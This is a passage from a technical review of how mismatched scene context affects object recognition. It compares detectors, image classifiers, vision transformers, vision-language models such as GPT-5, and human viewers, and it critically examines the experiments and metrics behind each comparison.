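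The peak also depends on the scale. When the researchers ranked pairs by how often they occurred together, without adjusting for how common the object and scene were separately, average precision rose sharply and then levelled off, with no later fall for the most frequent pairs. On this scale, three of the five detectors missed 2 to 15 percent fewer objects than in the original photographs, while the other two missed 19 and 23 percent more. All five still reported 32 to 39 percent fewer detections. The number of detections therefore drops whichever scale is used, but the rise in missed objects depends on the scale.

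To check for compositing artifacts, the researchers repeated the main test with five levels of blending, from simple pasting to strong smoothing and brightness matching. The size of the drop varied, but the shape of the curve stayed the same. None of these settings corrected the direction of the light, added a proper shadow or gave the object a realistic size for its new scene.

The researchers also moved an object to a different place in its own photograph and filled the hole it left, which gives a rough idea of how much editing alone increases errors. Missed objects rose by about 16 percent on average, far less than on new natural backgrounds, even though the new position could have caused some of the errors. But the rise was 41 percent for Faster R-CNN, so the effect of editing isn't negligible for every detector.

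### Ranking pairs by class weights

*How Far Is Too Far?* measures distance between classes inside a classifier. The final layer stores a list of numbers, called weights, for each class. To score a class, it multiplies these weights by the features that earlier layers computed for the picture and adds up the results. Two classes with similar weights tend to receive high scores for the same pictures.

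For classes i and j with weights wᵢ and wⱼ, the distance is

D(i, j) = 1 − (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ × ‖wⱼ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. Real classifiers have hundreds or thousands of weights per class, but in an example with only two, weights of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give a distance of 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Weights of (3, 4) and (4, −3) give a distance of 1. The researchers adjusted the distances from ten classifiers for differences in spread, averaged them, and ranked every class by its distance from every other.

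They made each background by removing the object from an ImageNet photograph with an inpainting program and checking the result by eye. They assigned each background the class of the removed object and pasted in cut-out objects from 918 classes. On a background from a photograph of a hen, other birds would rank as close and a television would probably rank as distant.

All 35 classifiers became less accurate as the distance increased. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 nearest, and 14.5 points lower on average. Accuracy must have changed faster near at least one end of the scale, because the typical slope of 0.93 points per 100 ranks would produce a drop of only about 9 points across the whole scale.

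Accuracy tended to fall with distance or stay level for 184 of the 260 backgrounds, and to rise for the other 76. Declines were more common for natural scenes such as fields and rivers, while rises were more common for rooms, roads and other scenes associated with people. The researchers suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs there, but they haven't tested this.

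### Checks on the decline

Some decline is to be expected from the way the scale works. Suppose, as a simplification, that the features of a composite are the sum of a part from the object and a part from the background:

score for class i ≈ wᵢ · h_object + wᵢ · h_background

If a farmyard raises the score for "hen", it will usually also raise the scores of classes with similar weights. The background would then help the classifier recognise a pasted cockerel, but would help little with a pasted television. Any classifier that uses the background is therefore likely to lose some accuracy as the pasted object's class becomes less similar to the class that fits the scene. Because some decline is expected, its size is more informative than its direction.

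Eight of the ten classifiers used to build the scale were also among the 35 tested, which could have biased the result. The average drop was 15.4 points for those eight and 13.3 points for 21 classifiers from families that hadn't contributed to the scale. The researchers also built scales from three networks that had learned visual features without labels, adding a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, and found average drops of 8 to 12 points. The result therefore doesn't come from testing classifiers on a scale they helped build, although every version of the scale used ImageNet's labels at some stage.

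The researchers checked unusually thoroughly for compositing artifacts. The decline, like the background gap, is measured between composites, so any harm from pasting that is the same at every distance cancels out. The researchers chose each object's position and approximate size at random, then tested 18 properties of the composites that might still vary with distance. None had a correlation with distance above 0.027. The area of the object's box had the largest estimated effect, and it might account for 0.4 points of the 14.5-point decline.

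The difficulty of individual cut-outs mattered more. After the researchers adjusted for position, size, background and cut-out, the drop between the two ends of the scale shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. About a third of the original drop may therefore have occurred because harder cut-outs appeared more often at greater distances. The slope remained negative for all 35 classifiers. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, adjusting for contrast at the object's edges made almost no difference.

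These adjustments can't remove flaws specific to a particular pairing of object and scene, such as mismatched light. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate these visual mismatches from mismatches in meaning.

### Why the curves differ

NPMI depends on whether an object and a scene occur together, while the class-weight scale depends on whether a new object resembles the one it replaces. If a lifeboat replaces a shark in a photograph of an otherwise empty sea, the lifeboat and the sea might score high on NPMI because a lifeboat fits that scene. The class-weight scale would probably treat the lifeboat as distant from the shark because the two look nothing alike.

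*How Far Is Too Far?* shows how much the choice of scale matters. Using the same composites and the same predictions, the researchers ranked the pairs in other ways:

- With distances based on CLIP's representation of the class names, average accuracy fell at first and then rose above its starting level.
- With distances in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, accuracy was lowest in the middle and higher at both ends.
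- With distances based on how similar photographs of the two classes look to a network called DINOv2, accuracy again dipped in the middle and finished about 2 points above where it had started.

These curves dip in the middle, where the curve for detectors peaks. Only the order of the pairs had changed, while the pictures and classifiers stayed the same. A claim that errors grow steadily with mismatch is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how mismatch was measured.

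How much errors grow may also depend on the task. A familiar scene can help a classifier by raising the score of the right label, but a detector also has to locate the object. The objects in ImageNet-OOC1k were typically about half the width or height of the picture, so they should have been relatively easy to locate.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, helped separate the two explanations by testing a classifier, CLIP, with word pairs ranked by pointwise mutual information, the numerator of the NPMI formula. They counted how often pairs of words appeared together in the captions of LAION-400M, CLIP's training data, and generated 200,000 pictures that each showed an ImageNet object with something else. Accuracy rose steadily with the co-occurrence score, with a correlation of 0.97, and was 14 points higher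 for the top 5 percent of pairs than for the bottom 5 percent.

Pasting small pictures of other objects onto ImageNet photographs produced a similar but weaker pattern. The correlation was 0.75, and the difference between the top and bottom 5 percent was 10 points.

The lack of a peak in the middle suggests that ranking by co-occurrence doesn't produce one by itself, and that detection may contribute to such a peak. However, Qu and Xie paired objects with other objects rather than with scenes, and captions are an imperfect record of what photographs show. A more direct test would be to run detectors and classifiers on the same composites and rank the pairs on both scales.

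### Where detectors lose the object

To test whether detectors propose fewer boxes or only assign them lower confidence, *ContextShift* counted the objects that had at least one candidate box with an overlap of 0.5 or more and a confidence of at least 0.01, far below the usual cut-off of 0.25. The table compares composites with the original photographs.

| NPMI of object and new background | Change in share of objects with a candidate box | Change in confidence of the best candidate |
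|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

The share of objects with a candidate box fell much more than the confidence of the remaining candidates. Lowering the confidence cut-off recovered some of the missed objects, but a large gap remained even with the cut-off near zero.

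The confidence figures are likely to understate the change, because they cover only objects that had a candidate box both before and after the edit. An object whose confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.005 would count as having lost its box and wouldn't lower the average in the last column. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a missing box from one with almost no confidence. The difference hardly matters to someone using the detector, since neither result would be of much use.

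If detectors miss objects in unusual surroundings because their training pictures rarely show them there, adding such pictures should help. The researchers retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs, then trained eight other versions, each with about 11,000 edited pictures added. For one version, the added pictures showed objects on new natural backgrounds. For the others, they showed objects on plain or noisy backgrounds, or objects that had been shrunk, enlarged, rotated or moved.

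On 990 unedited photographs, average precision rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904, and missed objects fell by 9 to 22 percent. These two results appear to be the same measurement, because average precision and missed objects per image add up to exactly 1 for all nine versions.

The reason the extra pictures helped is also unclear. Noise backgrounds gave the best result, and shrinking objects helped slightly more than new natural backgrounds did. Because different edits gave such similar gains, the improvement might come from general variety in the pictures rather than from learning to separate objects from scenes. The researchers did not test adding the same number of unedited pictures, although they cite earlier findings that repeating photographs lowers performance.

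Retraining did little to fix the original problem, the loss of precision on new natural backgrounds. The version trained without edited pictures kept only 34.6 percent of its average precision, and the version trained on such backgrounds kept 38.5 percent. The published YOLO26M had kept 93 percent in the main experiment, so the two tests must differ in more than the training.

*ContextShift* also reports that training on new backgrounds improved performance by 11.3 points on kinds of edit that the detector hadn't trained on. But this figure compares the retrained detector's average over four kinds of edit with the other detector's average over five, including the hardest. Over the same four, the averages differ by less than one point.

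### Where vision transformers lose the object

Classifiers don't propose boxes, so *How Far Is Too Far?* looked for the object inside the vision transformer ViT-B/16. This network divides a picture into 196 patches and computes a list of features for each. It also has a summary, another list of features that collects information from the patches layer by layer. The network uses only the summary to choose its label.

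The researchers applied the final layer's class weights separately to each patch in 75,000 composites. This gives the label that each patch would receive if it were the summary. ViT-B/16 labelled 57.2 percent of the composites correctly. In another 14.1 percent, which the researchers call "found but lost", its label was wrong even though at least 20 patches indicated the correct class. In the remaining 28.7 percent, its label was wrong and fewer than 20 patches did.

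Found-but-lost cases make up about a third of the errors. In 98.7 percent of them, the correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes, typically in second place. The patches in these cases continued to shift towards the object in the last layer, while the summary moved away from it.

However, these cases explain little of the fall in accuracy with distance, because their share changed only modestly along the scale. In most of the additional errors, few patches indicated the object at all, so any evidence for it must have been weak or lost before the final summary.

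A patch can also indicate the object without containing any of it. The cut-outs covered about 10 percent of the picture on average, or roughly 20 patches, but in the clearest successes an average of 142 patches indicated the object by the end. By then, the network had evidently spread information about the object well beyond its outline, so the patches don't show where the evidence came from.

The researchers then tested whether they could recover some of the lost objects. Their rule replaced the network's first choice with its second when the two scores were close, the patches that indicated the second choice formed a tighter cluster, and the classes were not too similar. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and 428 other errors, but made 456 correct labels wrong. The net gain was 4,249 pictures, or 5.7 percentage points.

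That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the rule's thresholds on the same composites they used to measure the gain. With the same thresholds, the rule added only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers. One of these averages its patches instead of using a separate summary, yet 14.9 percent of its predictions were still found-but-lost cases, so the problem is not specific to networks with a separate summary.

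### Tracing the background through the layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied which layers come to depend on the background during training. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They trained one copy of a network on pictures whose backgrounds nearly always matched the kind of bird, and another on the same birds with random backgrounds. They also trained mixed networks, in which some layers learned from one set of pictures and the rest from the other.

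Suppose the network trained on random backgrounds has an error rate of 5 percent on a random-background test, and the one trained on matching backgrounds has an error rate of 25 percent on the same test. Keeping the second network's early layers and retraining its later layers on random backgrounds lowers its error rate to 11 percent. The remaining 6 of the 20 additional percentage points are due to information about the bird that the early layers have lost and that retraining the later layers can't restore.

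Tsoy and Konstantinov found no single group of layers that accounted for the whole increase in error. Early layers generally contributed more by encoding the misleading cue, and later layers more by discarding features of the object, but this pattern varied considerably between datasets and types of network.

A recent preprint suggests that the influence of a background also moves as the network processes a picture. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on an original picture and on a version without a certain cue, such as the usual background. At one layer at a time, they replaced the features at the cue's original location with those from the second version. They then measured how much of the cue's effect on the score disappeared:

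W = (s_original − s_replaced) / (s_original − s_without cue)

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 6 with water in the background and 2 without it, a difference of 4. If replacing the water's features at an early layer lowers the score from 6 to 3, it removes 3/4 of that difference, so W is 3/4. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 5.5, W is 1/8.

Wang and Lu tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset that pairs cars with misleading scenes and objects. In 86 to 93 percent of the cases they kept for analysis, replacing the features stopped having much effect at some point in the network, typically 57 to 66 percent of the way through. By then, the cue's influence had presumably spread to features elsewhere, which would fit the spread of object information across patches in ViT-B/16.

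The result has not yet been replicated. The analysis included only pictures that had a mask showing exactly where the cue was and in which removing the cue clearly lowered the score. Both datasets also consist of composites with unusually strong links between label and surroundings. The influence of any one cue may be harder to trace in ordinary photographs, where several weaker cues support the same label.

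## Whether people make the same errors

Much of the support for the view that context is a sensible prior comes from human vision. People do use context, but that doesn't show that a mismatched scene reduces their accuracy as much as it reduces a network's, or that it still misleads them when the object is large and they have plenty of time to look. Most experiments show each picture for a fifth of a second or less, so they mainly test whether people use context at all.

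### Line drawings and guesses

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, studied what happens when an object breaks one of the five usual relations with its surroundings. In *On the Semantics of a Glance at a Scene*, Biederman describes moving an object within a scene or into a different one so that it broke one to three of these relations, for example by floating in the air or appearing in a scene where it was unlikely to be found.

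Viewers read the name of an object, glimpsed a line drawing of a scene and judged whether the object was in it. *Statistics of high-level scene context* (Greene, 2013) summarises the results. Breaking any of the expected relations between an object and its scene made people slower and less accurate, and breaking several was worse than breaking one. Violations of meaning, such as an unlikely object, impaired performance about as much as violations of physics, such as a floating one. This suggested that people grasp the kind of scene early enough for it to affect how they recognise the objects.

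The psychologists Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson objected that the viewers may have been guessing. Someone who has just read "fire hydrant" and glimpses a street is inclined to say yes, whether or not the street contains a hydrant. Psychologists call this a response bias. To separate it from real detection, they use a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H, the hit rate, is the share of pictures containing the object for which the viewer says yes. F, the false alarm rate, is the share of pictures without the object for which the viewer says yes. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A viewer who can't tell the two kinds of picture apart has a d′ of zero.

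According to *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects*, Biederman's viewers gave more false alarms in matching scenes, but his calculation pooled them with those from mismatched scenes.

| Scene | Hits | False alarms | d′ from the scene's own false alarms | d′ from pooled false alarms (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Mismatched | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.78 |

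These viewers detect the object equally well in both scenes but say yes more readily when it fits the scene. Pooling makes the extra yes responses look like better detection.

To remove the bias, Hollingworth showed viewers the object's name after the scene instead of before it (*Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, 1998). In one experiment, whether the object fit the scene then made no difference, and in another, viewers did better with objects that didn't fit. In *Object identification is isolated from scene semantic constraint*, Hollingworth and Henderson had viewers choose between two examples of the same kind of object, and viewers did no better when the objects fit the scene.

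These results are good evidence that the early experiments exaggerated the effect of context. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because a question asked after the picture has gone also tests memory. Gong, Xuan and colleagues (2017) review eye-movement studies in *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* and report that people tend to look sooner and longer at objects that don't fit the scene. The extra attention could make these objects easier to remember, which might hide some difficulty in recognising them.

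### Naming an object after a glimpse

Partly because of this criticism, researchers began asking people to name what they had seen. In 2004, Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter pasted objects into photographs, for example a priest in a church or on a football field. They showed each picture for 80 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move, and followed it with a mask, a meaningless picture that interrupts processing. Viewers then typed the object's name, and were more accurate when the scene matched the object. Other viewers named the background, and were also more accurate when the two matched.

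Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, repeated the experiment in Italian with the original pictures and exposure time. Five raters, who saw each object without its background, decided which answers were correct. The researchers then tested whether colour or shape could explain the difference. They made new grey pictures in which each object had a partner of similar shape that belonged in a different scene, such as a street light and a living-room lamp. In a third experiment, they marked a location before each picture appeared, and the object was there about two-thirds of the time.

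| Pictures, all shown for 80 ms | Viewers | Correct in matching scenes | Correct in mismatched scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colour pictures | 12 | 77.4% | 56.0% |
| Grey pictures, similar shapes | 14 | 63.0% | 49.7% |
| Grey pictures, location marked | 18 | 52.6% | 46.4% |

The difference shrank from 21 points to 13 and then to 6, but remained statistically significant. Colour and shape may account for part of the original difference, but the second experiment also used different objects and scenes, so the figures don't show how much. The scene affected naming whether or not the marked location was correct. Munneke and colleagues conclude that people don't have to attend to the background for it to influence them.

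Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, write that response bias can't explain results like these. That claim seems too strong. A viewer who recognized only that something was a lamp could guess an indoor lamp in a living room and an outdoor one in a street. Such guesses would raise accuracy in matching scenes and lower it in mismatched ones. They would be a reasonable use of context under Bayes' rule, but they wouldn't show that the scene had changed how the object looked.

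Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, made this kind of guessing much less useful by asking people to reproduce an object's state, such as how far open a laptop was or how full a glass was. Viewers couldn't work out how far open a laptop was from knowing that laptops belong in offices. Each object could be in any of 20 states. Viewers saw the scene alone, then briefly saw the object in it, then a mask, and finally adjusted a picture of the object to match what they had seen.

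In data from 116 people, errors were about 9 percent larger in mismatched scenes than in a control condition where two scenes overlapped. This suggests that the scene affects how people perceive the object's details as well as which name they choose. But the effect was very small. Scene type accounted for only about 0.2 percent of the variation in errors, and the first of the three experiments showed no clear difference.

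Matching scenes gave no advantage over the control. Lauer and colleagues had found a similar result when people named objects pasted onto scenes or onto scrambled patches of material. Compared with the scrambled patches, mismatched scenes roughly halved the odds of a correct answer, while matching scenes didn't significantly help. An earlier study by the same group had found that matching scenes helped and mismatched scenes hurt. The argument that context is a useful prior depends on matching scenes helping, since a prior that only did harm wouldn't be useful. The best evidence that they help comes from objects that are much harder to see.

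### Without the object, or without the scene

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) compared people with AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They merged ImageNet's 1000 classes into 127 so that people could remember them. They made one set of pictures cropped to the object and another with the object's bounding box blacked out, and trained a separate copy of AlexNet on each. The volunteers knew the classes and spent about two minutes on each picture, ranking five answers.

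| Visible part | People, top-1 | AlexNet, top-1 | People, top-5 | AlexNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 81.3% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| Background only | 18.4% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 73.8% |

People were somewhat more accurate than the network when shown only the object, but the network was more than twice as accurate as people when shown only the background. Zhu and colleagues conclude that networks rely more on context than people do.

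The comparison shows what a network can learn from backgrounds, not how much an ordinary network relies on them. The background network had trained on 289,031 pictures with the object blacked out, while the volunteers had no such practice. With all 1000 classes, the background network correctly named 14.4 percent of the missing objects, compared with 3.8 percent for a copy of AlexNet trained on whole photographs. That copy hadn't trained on pictures with black boxes, which may have lowered its score. The background network could also have learned from the shape and size of the box, and from habits of ImageNet's photographers that people wouldn't know from daily life.

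In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) gave people some of the practice that Zhu's volunteers lacked. They replaced household objects with unfamiliar shapes in videos of simulated homes. After watching 40 short clips, participants saw new ones and had to work out which shape a black box was covering. They had unlimited time and took about 13 seconds on average. Even people who had never received labels for the shapes did better than chance.

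Several networks did better still, and the best, SeCo, beat both the people who learned with labels and those who learned without them. The networks had also learned from large collections of photographs, whereas the participants had their everyday knowledge of homes and 40 clips. People who trained for longer in a laboratory were 9.7 points more accurate than the online participants, so the online scores understate what people can do.

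Both comparisons suggest that networks are at least as good as people at inferring a hidden object from its surroundings. Neither tests what happens when the object is visible and the surroundings point to a different object.

### The same pictures for people and networks

Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people for each of ten experiments with COCO photographs. A box marked where the object would be, then the picture appeared, usually for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer typed one word. An answer counted as correct if it matched one given by other people who had viewed the whole photograph with no time limit.

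People correctly named 14 percent of the smallest objects and 67 percent of the largest when the picture was cropped to the object. Seeing the whole photograph helped people more than it helped CATNet, the researchers' own network, on the smallest objects. It multiplied people's accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and 1.1 for the largest, and CATNet's by 2.5 and 1.05.

The researchers then altered the surroundings to find out what people were using:

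- Moderate blurring did no measurable harm, so people didn't need fine detail.
- Cutting the picture into four pieces and shuffling them made no difference, but shuffling 16 or 64 pieces lowered accuracy.
- Replacing the surroundings with a texture that had similar low-level statistics but no recognisable content gave slightly worse results than cropping.
- Showing the surroundings for only 25 milliseconds before the object was enough to help.

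Shuffling 16 pieces didn't significantly affect CATNet, so the network depended less than people did on the arrangement of the scene.

Bomatter and colleagues report accuracies for people and networks on these 1024-by-1280-pixel photographs and on composites made from them. Each cell in the table gives percent accuracy for people, then for CRTNet, the network the team designed.

| Object size in pixels | Untouched photograph | Pasted, matching scene | Pasted, mismatched scene | Object alone |
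|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–32 | 56.0 / 50.2 | 18.8 / 43.9 | 5.9 / 10.6 | 10.1 / 17.4 |
| 56–72 | 66.8 / 78.4 | 48.6 / 81.4 | 22.3 / 41.2 | 38.9 / 56.7 |
| 112–144 | 78.9 / 91.5 | 66.0 / 87.3 | 38.8 / 51.1 | 62.0 / 76.6 |
| 224–288 | 88.7 / 92.9 | 70.7 / 87.7 | 59.0 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 83.0 |

When an object was pasted into a different scene that matched it, people's accuracy fell by 13 to 37 percentage points, depending on the object's size. The accuracy of the model CRTNet fell by at most about 6 points, and rose by 3 at one object size. For the smallest objects, people's accuracy fell by 37 points from the original photograph when the new scene matched and by 50 when it didn't.

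Bomatter and colleagues suggest that wrong relative sizes, unnatural edges and the loss of clues specific to the original photograph may explain why objects are harder to recognize when pasted into another picture. People may notice these differences more than the network does. They may also use finer clues in the original, such as a computer mouse lying beside its keyboard, which another picture of a desk might not have in the right place.

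Mismatched scenes affected people less than CRTNet by one comparison and about equally by another. In the first, which works like the background gap, people scored 12 to 27 points lower on mismatched composites than on matching ones, and CRTNet scored 21 to 40 points lower. In the second, mismatched composites were compared with the object alone, and scores fell by 4 to 23 points for people and 7 to 26 for CRTNet. People did badly on all the composites, whereas CRTNet still benefited from a matching scene after pasting.

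CRTNet isn't typical of all networks either. CATNet lost 26 to 47 points between matching and mismatched composites, but a version of the detector Faster R-CNN that was given the object's true location lost only 5 to 14. At every size, it lost less than people did. The networks also had an easier task in one respect, because they chose from a fixed list of 55 classes while people could type any word.

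In the simulated homes, people's accuracy fell when objects floated, stood in unlikely places or were too large for the room. Small objects that were both floating and out of place were harder to name than the same kind of object on a plain background. Across 12 combinations of context and object size, CRTNet's accuracies correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.36 for CATNet.

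A high correlation is weak evidence that a network uses context as people do, because a version of CRTNet that based its answers only on the cropped object also reached 0.89. CATNet's correlation was only 0.36, although it was between 0.87 and 0.95 in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, so its resemblance to people evidently didn't carry over to the new pictures. Correlations between average accuracies also can't show whether people and networks fail on the same pictures, or whether people give wrong answers as strange as "mashed potato" for a backpack.

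### Large objects and more time

A misleading scene can make people misidentify even large objects if the glimpse is short enough. The largest objects in Bomatter and colleagues' table were about a quarter as tall as the photograph. People named 59 percent of them correctly in mismatched scenes and 77 percent when the objects appeared alone. Pasting the objects into scenes explains some of that loss, because accuracy was also lower in matching composites, at 71 percent. The 12-point difference between matching and mismatched composites is better evidence that the scene had an effect. The objects in Munneke and colleagues' first experiment were also large and clearly visible, and a misleading scene still lowered accuracy by 21 points when people saw the photograph for 80 milliseconds.

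Zhang and colleagues found little difference between exposures of 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds, but all of these are too short for a second look. When a mask followed the picture after 50 or 100 milliseconds, seeing the whole photograph helped people less, while their accuracy on cropped objects didn't change. This suggests that the brain keeps combining object and scene briefly after the picture disappears.

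The evidence on longer viewing is indirect. *Similar mechanisms of temporary bindings for identity and location of objects* reports that eight people named objects in photographs of rooms before a memory experiment. Some objects fitted the room and others didn't, and naming agreement was 96 percent overall. If half the objects were out of place, agreement on those must have been at least 92 percent. But each object also appeared alone in a box next to the scene, which made it much easier to recognise.

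Gong and colleagues showed people pairs of scenes for 1.5 seconds and then asked whether anything had changed. People detected changes equally well whether or not the original object and background matched. This is consistent with the idea that a mismatched background stops impairing recognition when people have more time to look, but it doesn't test that idea directly, because people can notice a change without naming the object.

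A direct test would ask people to name large objects in mismatched scenes with no time limit. They would probably make few errors, since researchers routinely trust people to label such photographs. None of these experiments measured this, so the expectation rests on everyday experience.

### Whether human use of context justifies the machine's

The human evidence supports using context when an object is hard to make out. People recognize tiny objects much better when they can see the surroundings, although this sometimes leads to errors. A classifier that uses context for a small or blurred object follows a strategy that works well for people, even if it is sometimes wrong.

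That defence is much weaker for a large object in a sharp photograph. After an 80-millisecond glimpse, a person is uncertain even about a large object, so relying on the scene is reasonable, but a photograph given to a classifier doesn't disappear after 80 milliseconds. A single pass through a network arguably resembles a glimpse, and Zhang and colleagues matched each step of CATNet's calculation to 25 milliseconds of human viewing. This might help explain why the errors are similar, but it doesn't make them acceptable to someone who could have waited longer for a better answer.

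People also learn their expectations differently from networks, which learn theirs from training photographs. Markov and Võ found that each person's own rating of how well an object fitted the scene predicted errors better than the researchers' categories did. They suggest that the ratings reflect personal experience.

The experiments on people do not test exactly the kind of association that networks learn from how often things appear together. Greene points out that researchers have usually relied on intuition to choose objects that match a scene, and that they choose objects that could plausibly be there rather than ones that probably would be. For example, Davenport and Potter paired a sandcastle with a beach, although most beaches have no sandcastle. People may accept an object because they understand why it could be there, even if they have seldom seen it there.

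A person who notices something out of place can look again. People tend to look longer at objects that don't fit the scene, which suggests that they often do look again, and a second look may correct a first impression that came mostly from the scene. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, outputs its label after one pass.

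## Whether models trained with language have escaped the problem

Training with language hasn't removed the influence of context. Most of the networks described so far learned a fixed list of labels, while vision-language models such as CLIP learn from text. Some, such as Qwen3-VL, can answer questions about pictures. They use an image encoder to turn the picture into lists of features and a large language model to write the answer. In tests from 2025, models including GPT-5 still missed objects that didn't fit the scene and reported objects that fit the scene but weren't there.

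### CLIP and classifiers trained on labels

A caption can mention the grass as well as the cow, which might help a model learn that they are separate things. But captions also reflect which things usually appear together. Qu and Xie found that CLIP's accuracy rose steadily with how often two words appeared in the same caption. Agarwal and colleagues grouped CLIP's predictions by background and found that backgrounds such as railway tracks led it to predict trains.

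Some evidence does favour CLIP. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's usual method of classifying pictures, which matches their image features to text descriptions, with a simple classifier trained on the same features using labelled pictures. Text matching was less affected by spurious correlations in a particular dataset, probably because the descriptions don't depend on which cues happen to predict the labels there. In a test on skin lesions, the trained classifier came to rely on background features.

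Text matching could fail for other reasons, such as words with several meanings or lettering in the picture. Both methods used CLIP's encoder, so the comparison shows that training on labels can add shortcuts to CLIP. It doesn't show that CLIP has fewer shortcuts than a network trained only on labels. CounterAnimal, which compares CLIP models with such networks, showed little difference between models of similar accuracy.

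### Unexpected objects and expected absences

In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions about objects in COCO photographs. One photograph shows an office that unexpectedly contains a train. GPT-5 said there was no train, although it correctly reported a computer mouse. Another shows a baseball field with no sports ball. GPT-5 reported a ball, although it correctly said there was no car.

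The researchers chose the two kinds of object differently:

1. For present objects, they took the smaller half of the objects in a photograph, measured by area. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and asked whether each smaller one was there. They kept those for which it answered "no".
2. For absent objects, they found a similar-looking photograph and used CLIP to score how well the name of each object missing from it matched the picture. They kept the names with the highest scores.

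The resulting benchmark has 1,000 questions of each kind. The score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), averaged over "yes" and "no" answers. Random guessing scores about 50. Always giving the same answer scores 33.3, which is what Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored by answering "no" every time.

The table compares some of the scores with those on POPE, an earlier test with the same kind of question. The last two models are detectors that can search for any object by name.

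| Model | POPE | ORIC | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 10.0 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 | 11.8 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.0 | 74.8 | 12.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 88.1 | 74.4 | 13.8 |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.7 | 64.8 | 21.9 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 85.0 | 72.5 | 12.5 |
| OWLv2 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 14.5 |

Object size explains part of the drop from POPE to ORIC. Small objects make up 44.8 percent of the objects in ORIC but 27.6 percent in POPE. However, GPT-5 also did worse on large objects, finding 84.3 percent of them in ORIC compared with 94.3 percent in POPE.

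Li and colleagues made a better comparison by replacing randomly chosen objects with unexpected or expected ones. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for the random objects, then for the unexpected or expected ones.

| Model | Present: random / unexpected | Absent: random / expected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5 / 71.9 | 96.1 / 84.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0 / 74.3 | 97.2 / 83.9 |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9 / 68.8 | 97.8 / 81.8 |
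| Emu3-Chat | 67.3 / 48.8 | 97.3 / 81.2 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 95.5 / 91.6 | 85.5 / 53.1 |

GPT-5 missed 18 percent of random objects and 28 percent of unexpected ones. It wrongly reported 4 percent of random absent objects and 16 percent of expected ones. Context probably accounts for much of these differences, but CLIP can also give an absent object a high score because it looks like something in the picture. In a pilot study, for instance, one question was about a sheep in a photograph of a cow. A model that answers "yes" may have mistaken the cow for a sheep.

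In the pilot, the researchers kept the pictures and correct answers from 50 POPE questions but asked about different objects. GPT-5's score fell from 100 to 61, and three other models fell from 96–98 to about 58. Li and colleagues argue that the pictures can't have caused the drop because they stayed the same. But the new objects may have been smaller or harder to see.

They also checked the labels and the mismatch in 300 of the benchmark's questions by hand and found six faulty questions (2 percent). The mismatch was strong in 169 of the others and borderline in 125. They didn't measure how accurately people answer the questions, so the check can't show whether people would do better than GPT-5.

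Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same kind about other photographs. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. Its score on ORIC rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Accuracy rose from 84.7 to 89.8 percent on absent objects but only from 74.6 to 75.9 percent on present ones, so the model improved mainly at rejecting objects that weren't there. Its score on AMBER, a different test of invented objects, attributes and relations, rose from 87.5 to 90.5. Li and colleagues don't report the effect of training on 600 ordinary questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

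### Objects that fit less and less well

Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, varied how well an object fitted its scene. They removed an object from a COCO photograph and used an image generator to paint another of similar real-world size in its place. A piece of ham might replace a laptop on an office desk. They measured fit by how closely a model of word meanings related the object's name to the scene's. As a control, they replaced some objects with new ones of the same kind.

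Six vision-language models then named the object in a marked region. On average, they were right about 80 percent of the time for the original object and for a new one of the same kind. Accuracy was about 50 percent for objects of a different kind that fitted the scene well, and about 40 percent for those that fitted moderately or badly.

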